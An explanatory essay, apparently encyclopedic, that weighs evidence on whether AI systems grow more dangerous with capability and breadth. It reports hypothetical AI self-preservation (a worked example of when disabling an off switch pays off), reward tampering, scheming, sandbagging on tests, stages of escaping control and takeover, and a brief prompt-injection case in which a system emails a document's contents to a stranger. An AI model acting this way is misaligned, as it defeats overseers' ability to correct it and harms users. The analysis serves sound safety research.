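# Does an AI system's danger grow with its capability and breadth?

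## What the claim says and how danger is broken into parts

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how well they perform tasks and in how many kinds of task they perform well. Many researchers, developers and lawmakers believe that a system becomes more dangerous as it improves in either respect. *Chapter 02* (Grey and Segerie, 2024), from a textbook by the French Center for AI Safety, charts this belief with performance on one axis, generality on the other, and risk rising with both. The chapter cautions that the curves are only illustrative. A later version, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), summarizes the idea as "more capable AI systems create larger–scale risks".

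"Larger-scale" describes how big a harm could get, but not how likely it is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Danger in this sense is the harm people should expect from a system. By that measure, a system that could cause severe harm but almost never would may be less dangerous than one that frequently causes minor harm.

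### The basic terms

A locksmith can illustrate most of the terms used to describe an AI system's danger. Capability is how well a system performs the tasks it attempts, and how hard a task it can complete. A locksmith who can open a bank safe is more capable than one who can open only a garden shed. Breadth, which many writers call generality, is how many different kinds of task a system performs well. A locksmith who can also rewire houses and keep accounts has more breadth than one who can only open locks. Propensity is how often a system attempts a harmful act when it has the chance, such as how often a locksmith alone in a stranger's house steals jewellery. Affordances are what a system's situation allows it to do. A locksmith can do more when she has tools in her van and the owner is out. Safeguards, such as an alarm on the safe, stop harmful attempts or make them fail. Severity is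 how bad the harm is if it happens. Emptying a vault is more severe than stealing a bicycle.

In AI, people most often confuse capability with propensity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions and propensities as what it tends to do in real use. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adds that more capability always helps performance, whereas a propensity can hurt it by being too strong or too weak. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A timid system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, even though both may be able to do the arithmetic. When the researchers pushed six families of language models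 towards one tendency or its opposite, they predicted performance better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. They count any tendency as a propensity, but the narrower sense, the tendency to attempt harm, is the one that matters for danger. The word "attempt" here implies nothing about whether a system has a mind.

Whether a capability matters at all depends on the system's affordances. A system that writes persuasive letters cannot email them until someone connects it to an email account, a point Stix and colleagues make about email in general. They treat permissions, meaning what a system is authorized to do with its tools, as separate from affordances, though the wider sense of "affordances" includes both. A related term, autonomy, means how far a system acts without a person directing or checking each step. Severity also depends on the setting. Stix and colleagues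 contrast a system that transliterates old documents for an army with one that helps the same army choose targets.

Writers use different scales for severity, so two warnings of "catastrophe" may describe harms of very different sizes. Grey and Segerie call a harm catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), laws in California and New York apply the same word to risks that contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

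Size is distinct from both capability and breadth. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and its size is the number of its parameters, the numerical values it acquires in training. Larger models tend to be more capable, but other factors can outweigh size. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the initial stage and from extra computing power when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone. A finding about larger models therefore does not necessarily apply to more capable ones.

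### Four claims that often run together

The claim that more capable AI is more dangerous may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to the other three.

The mildest version of the claim is that the worst harm a system could potentially do rises with its capability and breadth. A counterexample would be a stronger system that could do nothing worse than a weaker one, even with its refusals removed and every useful tool supplied. That could happen where lack of skill is not the obstacle to causing harm. Bengio and colleagues write that it is still hard to assess how far material barriers hold back people who seek biological or chemical weapons. If those barriers are decisive, better instructions from a stronger system would add little to the danger.

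A second version is that propensity rises, meaning that more capable systems attempt harm more often per opportunity. If researchers put systems in the same tempting situations and attempt rates stayed level or fell as capability rose, that would count against this version. Such results should be discounted somewhat, because a low rate may partly reflect models recognizing the test. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The discount should be larger for more capable models if they are better at recognizing tests.

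Another claim is that expected harm rises as capability grows if safeguards and use stay the same. Replacing a weaker system with a stronger one, while keeping the same users, tools and monitoring, would test this. If total harm fell, the claim would be wrong in that case. Almost nobody gets to observe such a replacement, because developers tend to change the safeguards along with the model. In 2025, for example, several developers added protections to new releases after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Evidence on this claim therefore has to come mostly from experiments that hold these conditions constant.

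The most demanding version of the claim is that expected harm rises even after people have adapted. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected negative impacts of AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how they spread. It describes a chain from use to initial harm to wider impact. For example, a fraudster uses AI to write a convincing email (use), gets into a company's accounts (initial harm) and leaves it unable to pay its staff (impact). Staff training might prevent the initial harm, and insurance might reduce the impact. If harm, counted consistently, stayed level or fell as systems improved and spread, that would be evidence against the claim. A rising count would support the claim less than it appears to, because a widely used system causes more incidents than a little-used one of equal capability.

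People also rely on AI systems more as the systems improve. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that developers will run powerful systems at massive scale and with substantial affordances because doing so will be very productive. So expected harm could fall under fixed conditions of use but rise in the world as those conditions change, or the reverse.

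### Three routes to harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sorts harms partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user has bad intent, as when a hacker gets a system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the problem lies in the system, which pursues something its developers and users did not intend. The paper's example is a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though it "knows", in a broad sense, that they are wrong. Plain error requires no bad intent. For example, a system running a power grid might cause a blackout by overloading a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

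Greater capability plausibly affects each route to harm differently. It can directly reduce errors, and Shah and colleagues list improving AI capabilities among their remedies for mistakes. But more reliable systems are given bigger jobs, where the remaining mistakes do more harm. For misuse, capability increases uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a system's help than without it. Criminals can benefit from uplift as much as chemists or programmers do. Misalignment is the contested case, because capability might change both how often a system works against its developers and how well it does so.

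Reducing the danger from one route may even increase the danger from another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Roughly, a system that follows its user's wishes more faithfully is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm. They think the conflict is avoidable in principle, and recommend robustness, control methods and good governance to contain it.

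The three routes overlap. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of its developer's computers. Some harms fit none of the routes. Mass unemployment, for example, could follow from thousands of separate decisions to automate, with no single system at fault.

### Expected harm as a product

Risk analysts in other industries have long estimated danger by multiplying how often something could go wrong by how likely and how costly it is. For AI the calculation can take this form:

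expected harm = opportunities × chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × severity

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula for misuse, but replaces the first two terms with the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the yearly volume of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They then add up the differences. A further multiplier accounts for how the model is released. It equals 1 for a model that the public can reach only through the developer's servers, and can exceed 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify.

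The terms "attempt" and "success" have to be read more broadly for some routes to harm. For misuse, an attempt requires a person who tries to cause harm and a system that complies. For plain error, an attempt is a harmful step that nobody intended, and success means that nothing catches it in time.

Because the terms multiply, the product is zero if any term is zero. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that loss of human control over AI requires sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity. Safeguards can reduce different terms, since access limits remove opportunities, refusals lower the chance of an attempt, and monitoring lowers the chance of success. The mechanisms in the Redwood Research essay also affect different terms. A higher chance of misalignment makes attempts more likely, heavier use and wider affordances increase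 opportunities and severity, and greater skill raises the chance of success.

An attack's chance of success can rise steeply with skill. When an attack has several stages and all must work, Anterola and colleagues multiply together each stage's chance of success. With ten stages at 90% each, the whole attack succeeds about 35% of the time. Raising each stage to 99% more than doubles that, to about 90%.

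In an invented example that combines the terms, Model B is more capable than Model A and attempts harm a tenth as often, but it has five times as many opportunities and three times the success rate, and its harms are twice as severe.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Chance of an attempt | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Attempts | 100 | 50 |
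| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Successful attempts | 10 | 15 |
| Severity of each | 1 | 2 |
| Expected harm | 10 | 30 |

Model B behaves better on any test of propensity and makes half as many attempts in total, yet its expected harm is three times Model A's because its other terms have grown by a factor of 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. Its attempt rate would have to be 30 times below Model A's, at about 0.0000033, to match Model A's expected harm of 10, and lower still for Model B to be safer.

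The same figures show that one of the four claims can hold while another fails. If Model B had only Model A's million opportunities, its expected harm would be 6, less than Model A's 10, so the claim about fixed safeguards and use fails here even though the worst harm has doubled. Heavier use raises the total to 30. If defenders then improved enough to cut Model B's success rate back to 0.1, the total would return to 10.

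### What the product leaves out

An average hides the difference between frequent small harms and rare catastrophes. Ten harms of severity 1 every year give an expected yearly harm of 10, and so does a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a harm of severity 10 million. Few people would consider the two equivalent, especially if the large harm were irreversible. The second danger could also go unrecorded for years. Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably underestimates total risk where a few extreme events cause much of the damage, and they advise modelling those events separately.

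The terms can also depend on one another. More people may try an attack once it is more likely to work. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this link but leave it out of their calculations. A system might also attempt harm only where it would succeed. Suppose, in another invented case, that half of Model A's million opportunities are unguarded, with a 0.2 chance of success, and the other half have no chance. The average is still 0.1. If the model makes all its 100 attempts in the unguarded half, 20 succeed, but a tester who measured the two averages separately and multiplied them would predict 10. The product is correct only if the success rate comes from the attempts a system would make. The gap could widen with capability if more capable systems are better at telling when someone is watching.

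Reliable numbers are scarce for every term. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm also requires assessing the system's propensity to use it, and the science of measuring capability or propensity is still new. Estimates of severity are barely more reliable. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion for the world's yearly losses from cybercrime, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while the losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. They describe their values for success rates and attack volumes as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons.

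## Arguments that more capable systems are more dangerous

The case that danger grows with capability rests largely on arguments about how each term of the product would change, because there are few reliable numbers for any of them. For misalignment, Ryan Greenblatt lays out the steps most clearly in the Redwood Research essay. He argues that more capable systems are more dangerous because they are more likely to be misaligned, are used more heavily and are more skilled.

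### More attempts, and harder to notice

Greenblatt is concerned with severe misalignment, in which a system strategically deceives its developers and works against them. Some of a system's reasoning is opaque, meaning that it happens in internal calculations and not in words a person can read. He argues that a system capable of a lot of opaque reasoning could work out a deceptive plan without writing any of it down, so developers would be less likely to detect the problem or train it away. He expects opaque reasoning to grow as systems improve, though he concedes that this is not entirely obvious.

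Greenblatt also predicts that more of such systems' ability will come from reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards a system for its results. He thinks future designs may also let a model carry its intermediate thoughts forward as numbers instead of text, which researchers call "neuralese". In his view both changes make misalignment more likely, but neither follows from capability itself. If two systems are equally capable but only one reasons in readable text, his argument implies that the other is more dangerous, and developers can choose which to build.

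Unnoticed misalignment makes attempts more likely, and it also makes them more likely to succeed because developers do not guard against a problem they do not know about.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimated about a 25% chance that ordinary training methods would lead goal-directed systems to perform well in training in order to gain power later, if the systems were sophisticated enough to do so. He argued that if good performance in training is a good way to gain power, systems with a very wide variety of goals would have a reason to perform well. Greenblatt (2025), in *How will we update about scheming?*, also put the chance of such scheming at about 25%, for the first AIs that could make top human experts obsolete. Both figures are judgements, so their agreement should not be treated as agreement between two measurements.

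Some evidence counts against the idea that capability alone is enough to produce scheming. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* discusses models such as DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models know a great deal about AI training, have room to think about takeover plans and sometimes cheat to earn reward. Yet their written reasoning in ordinary training showed no trace of scheming, even in a version whose developers put no pressure on that reasoning to look harmless. This is weaker evidence about opaque reasoning, where Greenblatt thinks the problem lies. And Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* found that more capable models schemed more in tests designed to reveal scheming.

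### More use and fewer checks

People now keep AI systems out of many high-stakes jobs, limit their tools and check their work, most carefully where a mistake would be serious. Greenblatt thinks this is because the systems are mostly not good enough to justify heavier use. If he is right, these limits will loosen as systems improve. Systems would then have more opportunities to cause harm, and the harm would be more severe. Harmful attempts would also be more likely to succeed, because fewer people would be checking the systems' work.

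Competition could speed up the development of more dangerous systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that rivalry between companies and between countries favours systems that are more autonomous, and therefore more dangerous.

### Better odds for a harmful plan

Greenblatt divides the difficult task of undermining human control into stages, each of which demands skill. While still doing the work its developer assigned, a system might slowly weaken computer security or quietly sabotage safety research. To go further, it would have to escape control, for instance by running copies of itself that nobody monitors. Good control techniques raise the skill needed to escape. A completely reckless company could make escape easy, but the system would still have to out-compete humanity to take over, which is the last and hardest stage.

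Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also argue that loss of control becomes more probable as AI systems get better at hacking, deception and other skills they would need to break free. They add that other abilities, such as designing biological weapons or controlling robots, would increase the damage an escaped system could do.

If all these terms rise together, their product rises much faster than any one of them. Greenblatt expects risk to climb steeply around the time AI can replace large fractions of human intellectual work. He gives personal guesses of the risk from systems that speed up AI research and development by different amounts, expressing each as the chance of AI takeover that would be equally bad.

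| Effect on AI research and development | Greenblatt's guess: as bad as this chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Three times as fast | 0.25% |
| Ten times as fast | 5% |
| Fully automated | 25% |

Greenblatt's guesses are for risk that is "basically unmitigated". He imagines a company that makes no special effort against hidden, severe misalignment but still takes precautions that are useful for other reasons. The risk he guesses is twenty times higher at a tenfold speed-up than at a threefold one, and five times higher again at full automation. These figures are not based on a data set, and Greenblatt calls them very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the systems. He also assumes that affordances grow along with capability, so the figures do not test the claim that expected harm rises when use stays the same.

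Greenblatt thinks severe misalignment will probably become plausible, meaning more than 5% likely, well before the total risk is high, because misaligned systems would at first lack the skill and access to do much harm. If so, developers would have time to find such systems while they were still fairly weak. He is less confident of this order if models keep reasoning in readable text. In that case, severe misalignment might become plausible only once systems were very capable and had broad access, although he thinks the overall risk would be substantially lower.

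### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

The usual argument that a misaligned system would seek power, rather than do something odd but harmless, rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a system reasons to take the same intermediate steps. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even systems with harmless goals need careful design to keep them from behaving harmfully. He wrote that sufficiently advanced systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

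*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) pairs this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A highly intelligent system's only final goal might therefore be to calculate the digits of pi.

Such a system could still come into conflict with people. It will calculate more digits if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has reasons to acquire more computers, because they would produce more digits, and to prevent anyone from replacing its goal, because the calculating would then stop. A modest goal does not necessarily avoid the problem. In another of Bostrom's examples, a system with the goal of making 32 paperclips makes them, then keeps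 acquiring resources to recheck the count. It would continue as long as checking had no downside for it and no other action served the goal better.

These reasons have little effect until a system can plan well. Bostrom notes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize them. It is also more likely to gain by acting on them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people will switch a system off before it finishes a task. If it leaves the switch alone, it finishes 80% of the time. If it tries to disable the switch and fails, people will certainly shut it down. Tampering is the better choice only if it would work more than 80% of the time. So if two systems have the same goal, one with a 10% chance of disabling the switch does best to leave it alone, while one with a 95% chance does best to tamper.

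In this example, a higher chance of success causes the attempt, and multiplying the averages of the two terms would miss that link. The example also shows why good behaviour by a weak system may be poor evidence about a stronger one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to training a bear cub with fish. The cub does tricks to get the fish, but the adult bear can just take them. The equivalent for an AI system is reward tampering, which means seizing control of whatever supplies its reward. They cite theoretical work finding that, under mild assumptions, tampering is the best strategy for a system that maximizes long-run reward and is able to tamper.

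Greater capability can also make a badly chosen goal more harmful, even if the system never resists being switched off. Developers usually cannot write down exactly what they want, so they train a system on a measure that roughly tracks it. Improving the measure improves the real outcome at first, but past some point it makes the outcome worse, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an apocryphal nail factory that made masses of tiny, useless nails when its quota was set by number, and huge, useless ones when it was set by weight. A strong system may quickly pass the point where a measure fails, which a weak one may never reach.

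Bostrom himself describes several limits to instrumental convergence. Acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks advanced technology or faces rivals of similar power. An agent might even change its own goals, for example so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. The larger uncertainty is whether real systems have the stable, long-range goals that the argument assumes. In some experiments, models' errors became less consistent, whereas steadily pursuing a wrong goal would produce consistent errors.

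### Checking a system that outperforms its checkers

Bostrom returned to convergence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A commentary published that year by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, points out that the thesis makes the behaviour of very intelligent systems slightly more predictable, because people can guess their intermediate aims without knowing their final ones. Their methods are harder to predict. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that a person playing a top chess program can be certain of losing without being able to predict its moves. Someone who could predict every move would play as well as the program. For the same reason, people guarding against a system that plans better than they do may prepare for the wrong plan.

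Checking finished work is often easier than predicting it. A beginner who would never have found a checkmate can confirm that the king has no escape, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. But a flawed pension reform may look sound for decades, and sabotaged safety research may look like an ordinary dead end. The oversight argument is therefore strongest for tasks whose results are slow to appear or hard to judge.

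Poor checking does more damage during training, because training reinforces whatever the checkers approve. If they cannot tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one, they will reward systems for being convincing. Similarly, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that trying to detect deception without removing its causes may select for systems that hide it better.

People can, however, use AI to help with the checking. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, suggests using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. Greenblatt also discusses working out which weaker models developers can trust for this purpose. How well this works depends largely on whether the trusted models keep up with the systems they oversee. If they do, the relevant gap in capability is between one generation of AI and the next,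 which may be far smaller than the gap between AI and an unaided person.

### Better understanding and fewer mistakes

A natural reply to the paperclip example is that a system clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to know that nobody wanted it to. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical version of this point. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so systems that lack common sense never get important decisions to make.

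This is a strong objection when the danger is plain error. Better systems misread fewer instructions, and trials in low-stakes work expose many of those that still do. But the trials depend on people to run them and act on the results. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an untested update after which Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and the group says millions of people kept relying on its answers.

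The objection is weaker against misalignment, because a system can understand what people want without having it as a goal. A system that understands its testers well could pass their tests either because it shares their aims or because passing is useful to it for now. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internal workings, and better AI also helps to detect deception. Only evidence can settle whether detection improves faster than concealment.

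### The power that people grant

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the right thing to worry about is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that capability leads to loss of control only through power, so people can prevent that loss by limiting how much power capable systems get. Engineers already have many ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold, and making its actions reversible. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates the thesis, describes a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society, with risks arising when people deploy AI.

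They expect self-interest to encourage such limits, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They note that Waymo, a self-driving car company with a strong safety culture, succeeded in the market, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. They also cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Such failures help explain why hospitals and courts still mostly rely on simple statistical methods for decisions about individuals.

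AI Futures Project replies that the speed of adoption will depend on the boldest users rather than the most careful. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. That figure shows that use can spread quickly, but not that people have handed over much power, because a doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision. The sepsis example concerns a specialized tool that a hospital had to buy and install, so general systems that anyone can open in a browser may spread quite differently.

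Capability also affects how much power people grant AI systems, which is a deeper problem for the objection. If Greenblatt is right that developers will widen affordances because capable systems are productive, then capability becomes dangerous through the power it leads people to grant, and power is not an alternative explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves foresee a constant temptation to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, though they expect the resulting risks to discourage this. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

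The two sides also disagree about whether an AI system could take power that nobody gave it. AI Futures Project agrees that limits and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they will hold indefinitely. It compares the problem to that of a spy agency, which has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its staff are loyal. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is the wrong comparison, because they do not expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI.

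### Capability without agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that danger grows with the capability of agents, meaning systems that act in the world to achieve goals. They propose building what they call Scientist AI instead. Developers would train it to explain data and estimate how likely a statement is to be true given the evidence, and would not reward it for making anything happen. To keep its forecasts from influencing events, developers could ask it about an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect.

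Such a system would become safer as it became more capable, its designers argue. Its training problem has a single best solution, the correct set of probabilities, and more computing power would bring the system closer to that solution and so make it more accurate. If the designers are right, greater capability need not give a system a greater propensity to cause harm. However, the firm guarantee applies only in the limit of ever more computing power, and a real system could only approximate the solution.

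The system's owner could also turn the predictor into an agent, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, taking that action and reporting what happened. A later formal paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), offers guarantees against agency that arises inside the predictor but does not rule out the predictor's use in a larger system that acts. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a controlled version of such a system, in which an outer program proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates the consequences. Safety rules then determine whether the action can go ahead or needs human approval.

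Scientist AI addresses misalignment far better than misuse. It might bring the system's own harmful attempts close to zero, but an accurate answer about how to build a weapon would still help someone who wanted one. The proposal also does not reduce the demand for agents, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say the leading companies are increasingly trying to build.

### Defenders gain from the same progress

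Software that finds security flaws can help attackers, but it can also help companies fix those flaws first. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Google has added language models to its tools for testing open-source code, which helped it find more potential flaws. AI can also improve screening for dangerous genetic sequences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often favours defenders, and that restricting it could leave them without good tools while determined attackers built their own.

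But defenders often have to move more slowly. In a 2026 essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. They say misuse risk depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much society invests in resilience. They add that governments have been reluctant to make that investment.

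Physical limits can slow defence even more. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues imagine an AI that secretly prepares and releases a contagious, lethal virus. Friendly AI systems might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take months or years, during which many people could die. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defence earlier, where people buy the materials for a weapon. The answer differs by field because a software company can sometimes repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, but better AI alone cannot speed up a vaccine trial once a pathogen has been released.

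### Which steps need evidence

Almost by definition, a more capable system can carry out more harmful plans, because some of those plans are hard tasks. This assumes that its affordances and the defences against it stay the same, and it does not apply to harms that were never limited by skill. The claim that people cannot fully predict a system that outperforms them is almost as certain, although whether they can check its work depends on the task. Instrumental convergence follows fairly directly for an ideal planner with a lasting goal, but whether training produces such systems is an empirical question.

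It also takes evidence to settle whether more capable systems attempt harm more often, whether people relax their checks as systems improve, and whether defenders keep pace. The answers could change with training methods, competition and law. The argument about misuse needs fewer assumptions than the one about misalignment, because people who want to cause harm already exist. They become more dangerous if a system gives them new abilities faster than others learn to stop them.

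## Arguments that broader systems are more dangerous

A system can become more capable without becoming broader. For example, a chess program that improves from club level to world-champion level still cannot write an email. The arguments about breadth concern what changes when one system can both play chess and write emails.

### Plans that need several skills

Many harmful plans require several skills. To defraud a company, someone might have to find out who approves payments, get into an email account, write convincingly as a manager, forge an invoice and move the money before anyone notices. Suppose these five steps succeed or fail independently, and the plan fails if any step does. A specialist with a 0.95 chance at one step and 0.1 at the other four completes the plan about 0.01% of the time (0.95 × 0.1⁴). A generalist with a 0.6 chance at every step completes it about 8% of the time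 (0.6⁵), even though it never matches the specialist's best skill.

The generalist is about 800 times as likely to succeed as the specialist, but breadth explains only part of that gap, because the generalist's average skill is also higher (0.6 against 0.27). A system with the specialist's average skill of 0.27 at every step would complete the plan about 0.14% of the time. Spreading the same skill evenly therefore makes success about 15 times as likely, and the generalist's greater overall skill accounts for the rest. Improving weak skills helps the specialist most. Raising one of them from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles its chance of success, while perfecting its best skill increases that chance by only about 5%.

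The gap also depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. If their outcomes were instead as correlated as their odds allowed, perhaps because a careless victim misses every warning sign, the plan would work as often as its weakest step. The generalist would then succeed 60% of the time and the specialist 10%, a sixfold difference. Real plans probably fall between full independence and this degree of correlation.

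### More uses than anyone can test

A broad system also has more uses than its developer can test. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre counts a system as strongly general partly because it performs tasks nobody specifically trained it for. The developer of such a system therefore has no complete list of tasks to test.

Broader systems are harder to test because the same number of trials must cover more tasks. As a rule of thumb, if a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For a system with one task, a thousand trials without a failure put that limit at about 0.3%. If the same thousand trials are split evenly across 20 tasks, each task gets 50, and the limit for each rises to about 6%. Testers also need to check combinations of tasks, and 20 tasks form 190 pairs. A system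 might summarize documents safely and send emails safely, but when it does both, it might obey an instruction hidden in a document and email the contents to a stranger.

These figures are based on the assumption that testing one task reveals nothing about the others, which is too pessimistic. A general model uses many of the same internal mechanisms for everything it does, so a flaw in its behavior may show up in many tasks. Testers can also concentrate on the most severe harms, and a company can block most uses. A railway's ticket assistant, for example, needs access to timetables and payments but not to the signals. The argument that broader systems are more dangerous is strongest for models that anyone can download and modify, because the developer can't control how they are used or which tools they are given.

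Breadth can also prevent mistakes. Aguirre notes that narrow systems may handle unusual cases poorly because they are narrow. Driving is nominally one task, but he points out that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it reliably enough. A car that recognizes only vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings would be easier to test than one with wider knowledge, but it might not respond safely to a sofa in the road.

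### Knowledge beyond the assigned task

A program that plans routes for delivery vans might represent only roads, vans and times. If its measure of success is faulty, it may send vans on absurd journeys, but it cannot persuade the dispatcher to accept them, because it has no information about dispatchers. A broad system with the same faulty measure could send the dispatcher a reassuring message or change the file that records late deliveries.

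Different kinds of knowledge give a system different ways to depart from its assigned task. Knowledge of people helps it persuade or deceive them, and knowledge of computers helps it get around limits on its access. Knowledge of its own situation, which researchers call situational awareness, includes the fact that it is an AI system and any clues that its current task is a test. The previous section's argument that a system might gain by disabling its off switch requires this kind of knowledge, because a system cannot plan to disable a switch it does not represent.

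OpenAI reports that models appear to become more situationally aware as they become more capable, and that their awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment tests. It warns that more aware future models might fake good behaviour during training or get around oversight inside the company. These observations do not separate the effect of breadth from that of capability, because the leading models have gained both together.

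The same knowledge can make a system safer. A routing system that understands dispatchers can also work out that they would not want it to falsify the records. Aguirre described the language models of early 2025 as in "something of a sweet spot", able to understand what people wanted but not to plan elaborate deceptions. If that was right, models could become more dangerous as they get better at planning, even if they know no more about the world.

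### What varied training rewards

Developers usually make a system broad by training it on many kinds of task, and this variety may affect which habits the system learns. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, treats reinforcement learning as a process that selects among traits, such as a habit of working out what the grader will reward. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups.

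An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward, because that strategy can work across many environments (training tasks together with their scoring methods). Suppose a developer runs 10,000 rounds of training, split evenly among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 rounds of practice if there are 10 environments, but only 10 rounds if there are 1,000. A strategy that works in every environment can be practiced in all 10,000 rounds either way, so variety favors it over narrower tricks.

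A formula from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which borrows from population genetics, shows how selection works within a batch of training:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here Δθ is the gain in a behaviour's weight (on a logarithmic scale), κη is a constant that depends on the training method, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and Ā is the average advantage in reward of those attempts. If two behaviours have the same advantage, one that appears in 10% of attempts gains ten times as much per batch as one that appears in 1%. A rare behaviour may therefore stay rare for a long time even if it has a reward advantage. Beam's developers compared predictions with results across 318 training runs and found that they could forecast a behaviour's spread more accurately by combining its starting frequency with its reward advantage.

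*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explain how reasoning about reward could become dominant even if it starts out rare. The model divides attempts into those that involve this reasoning and those that just do the task. In a single environment, reasoning about reward becomes dominant if it starts with a higher score and the ordinary approach does not catch up quickly, or if the two start with equal scores and reasoning about reward improves much faster. With many environments, practice in one also helps in others. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skill does, it eventually dominates once there are enough environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes.

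The essay states that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not improve attempts that involve reasoning about reward. One reader argued that the model should include a penalty for learning each skill, because if reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill anyway, training may not favor adding it. The reader also noted that arithmetic works across many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking.

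The arithmetic example shows that variety may favour general strategies without favouring harmful ones. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits led to broad improvements in alignment. Even a model that seeks reward could behave well where the reward matches what people want. The danger arises where the two differ, and varied training may produce a model that looks for such differences in every new task.

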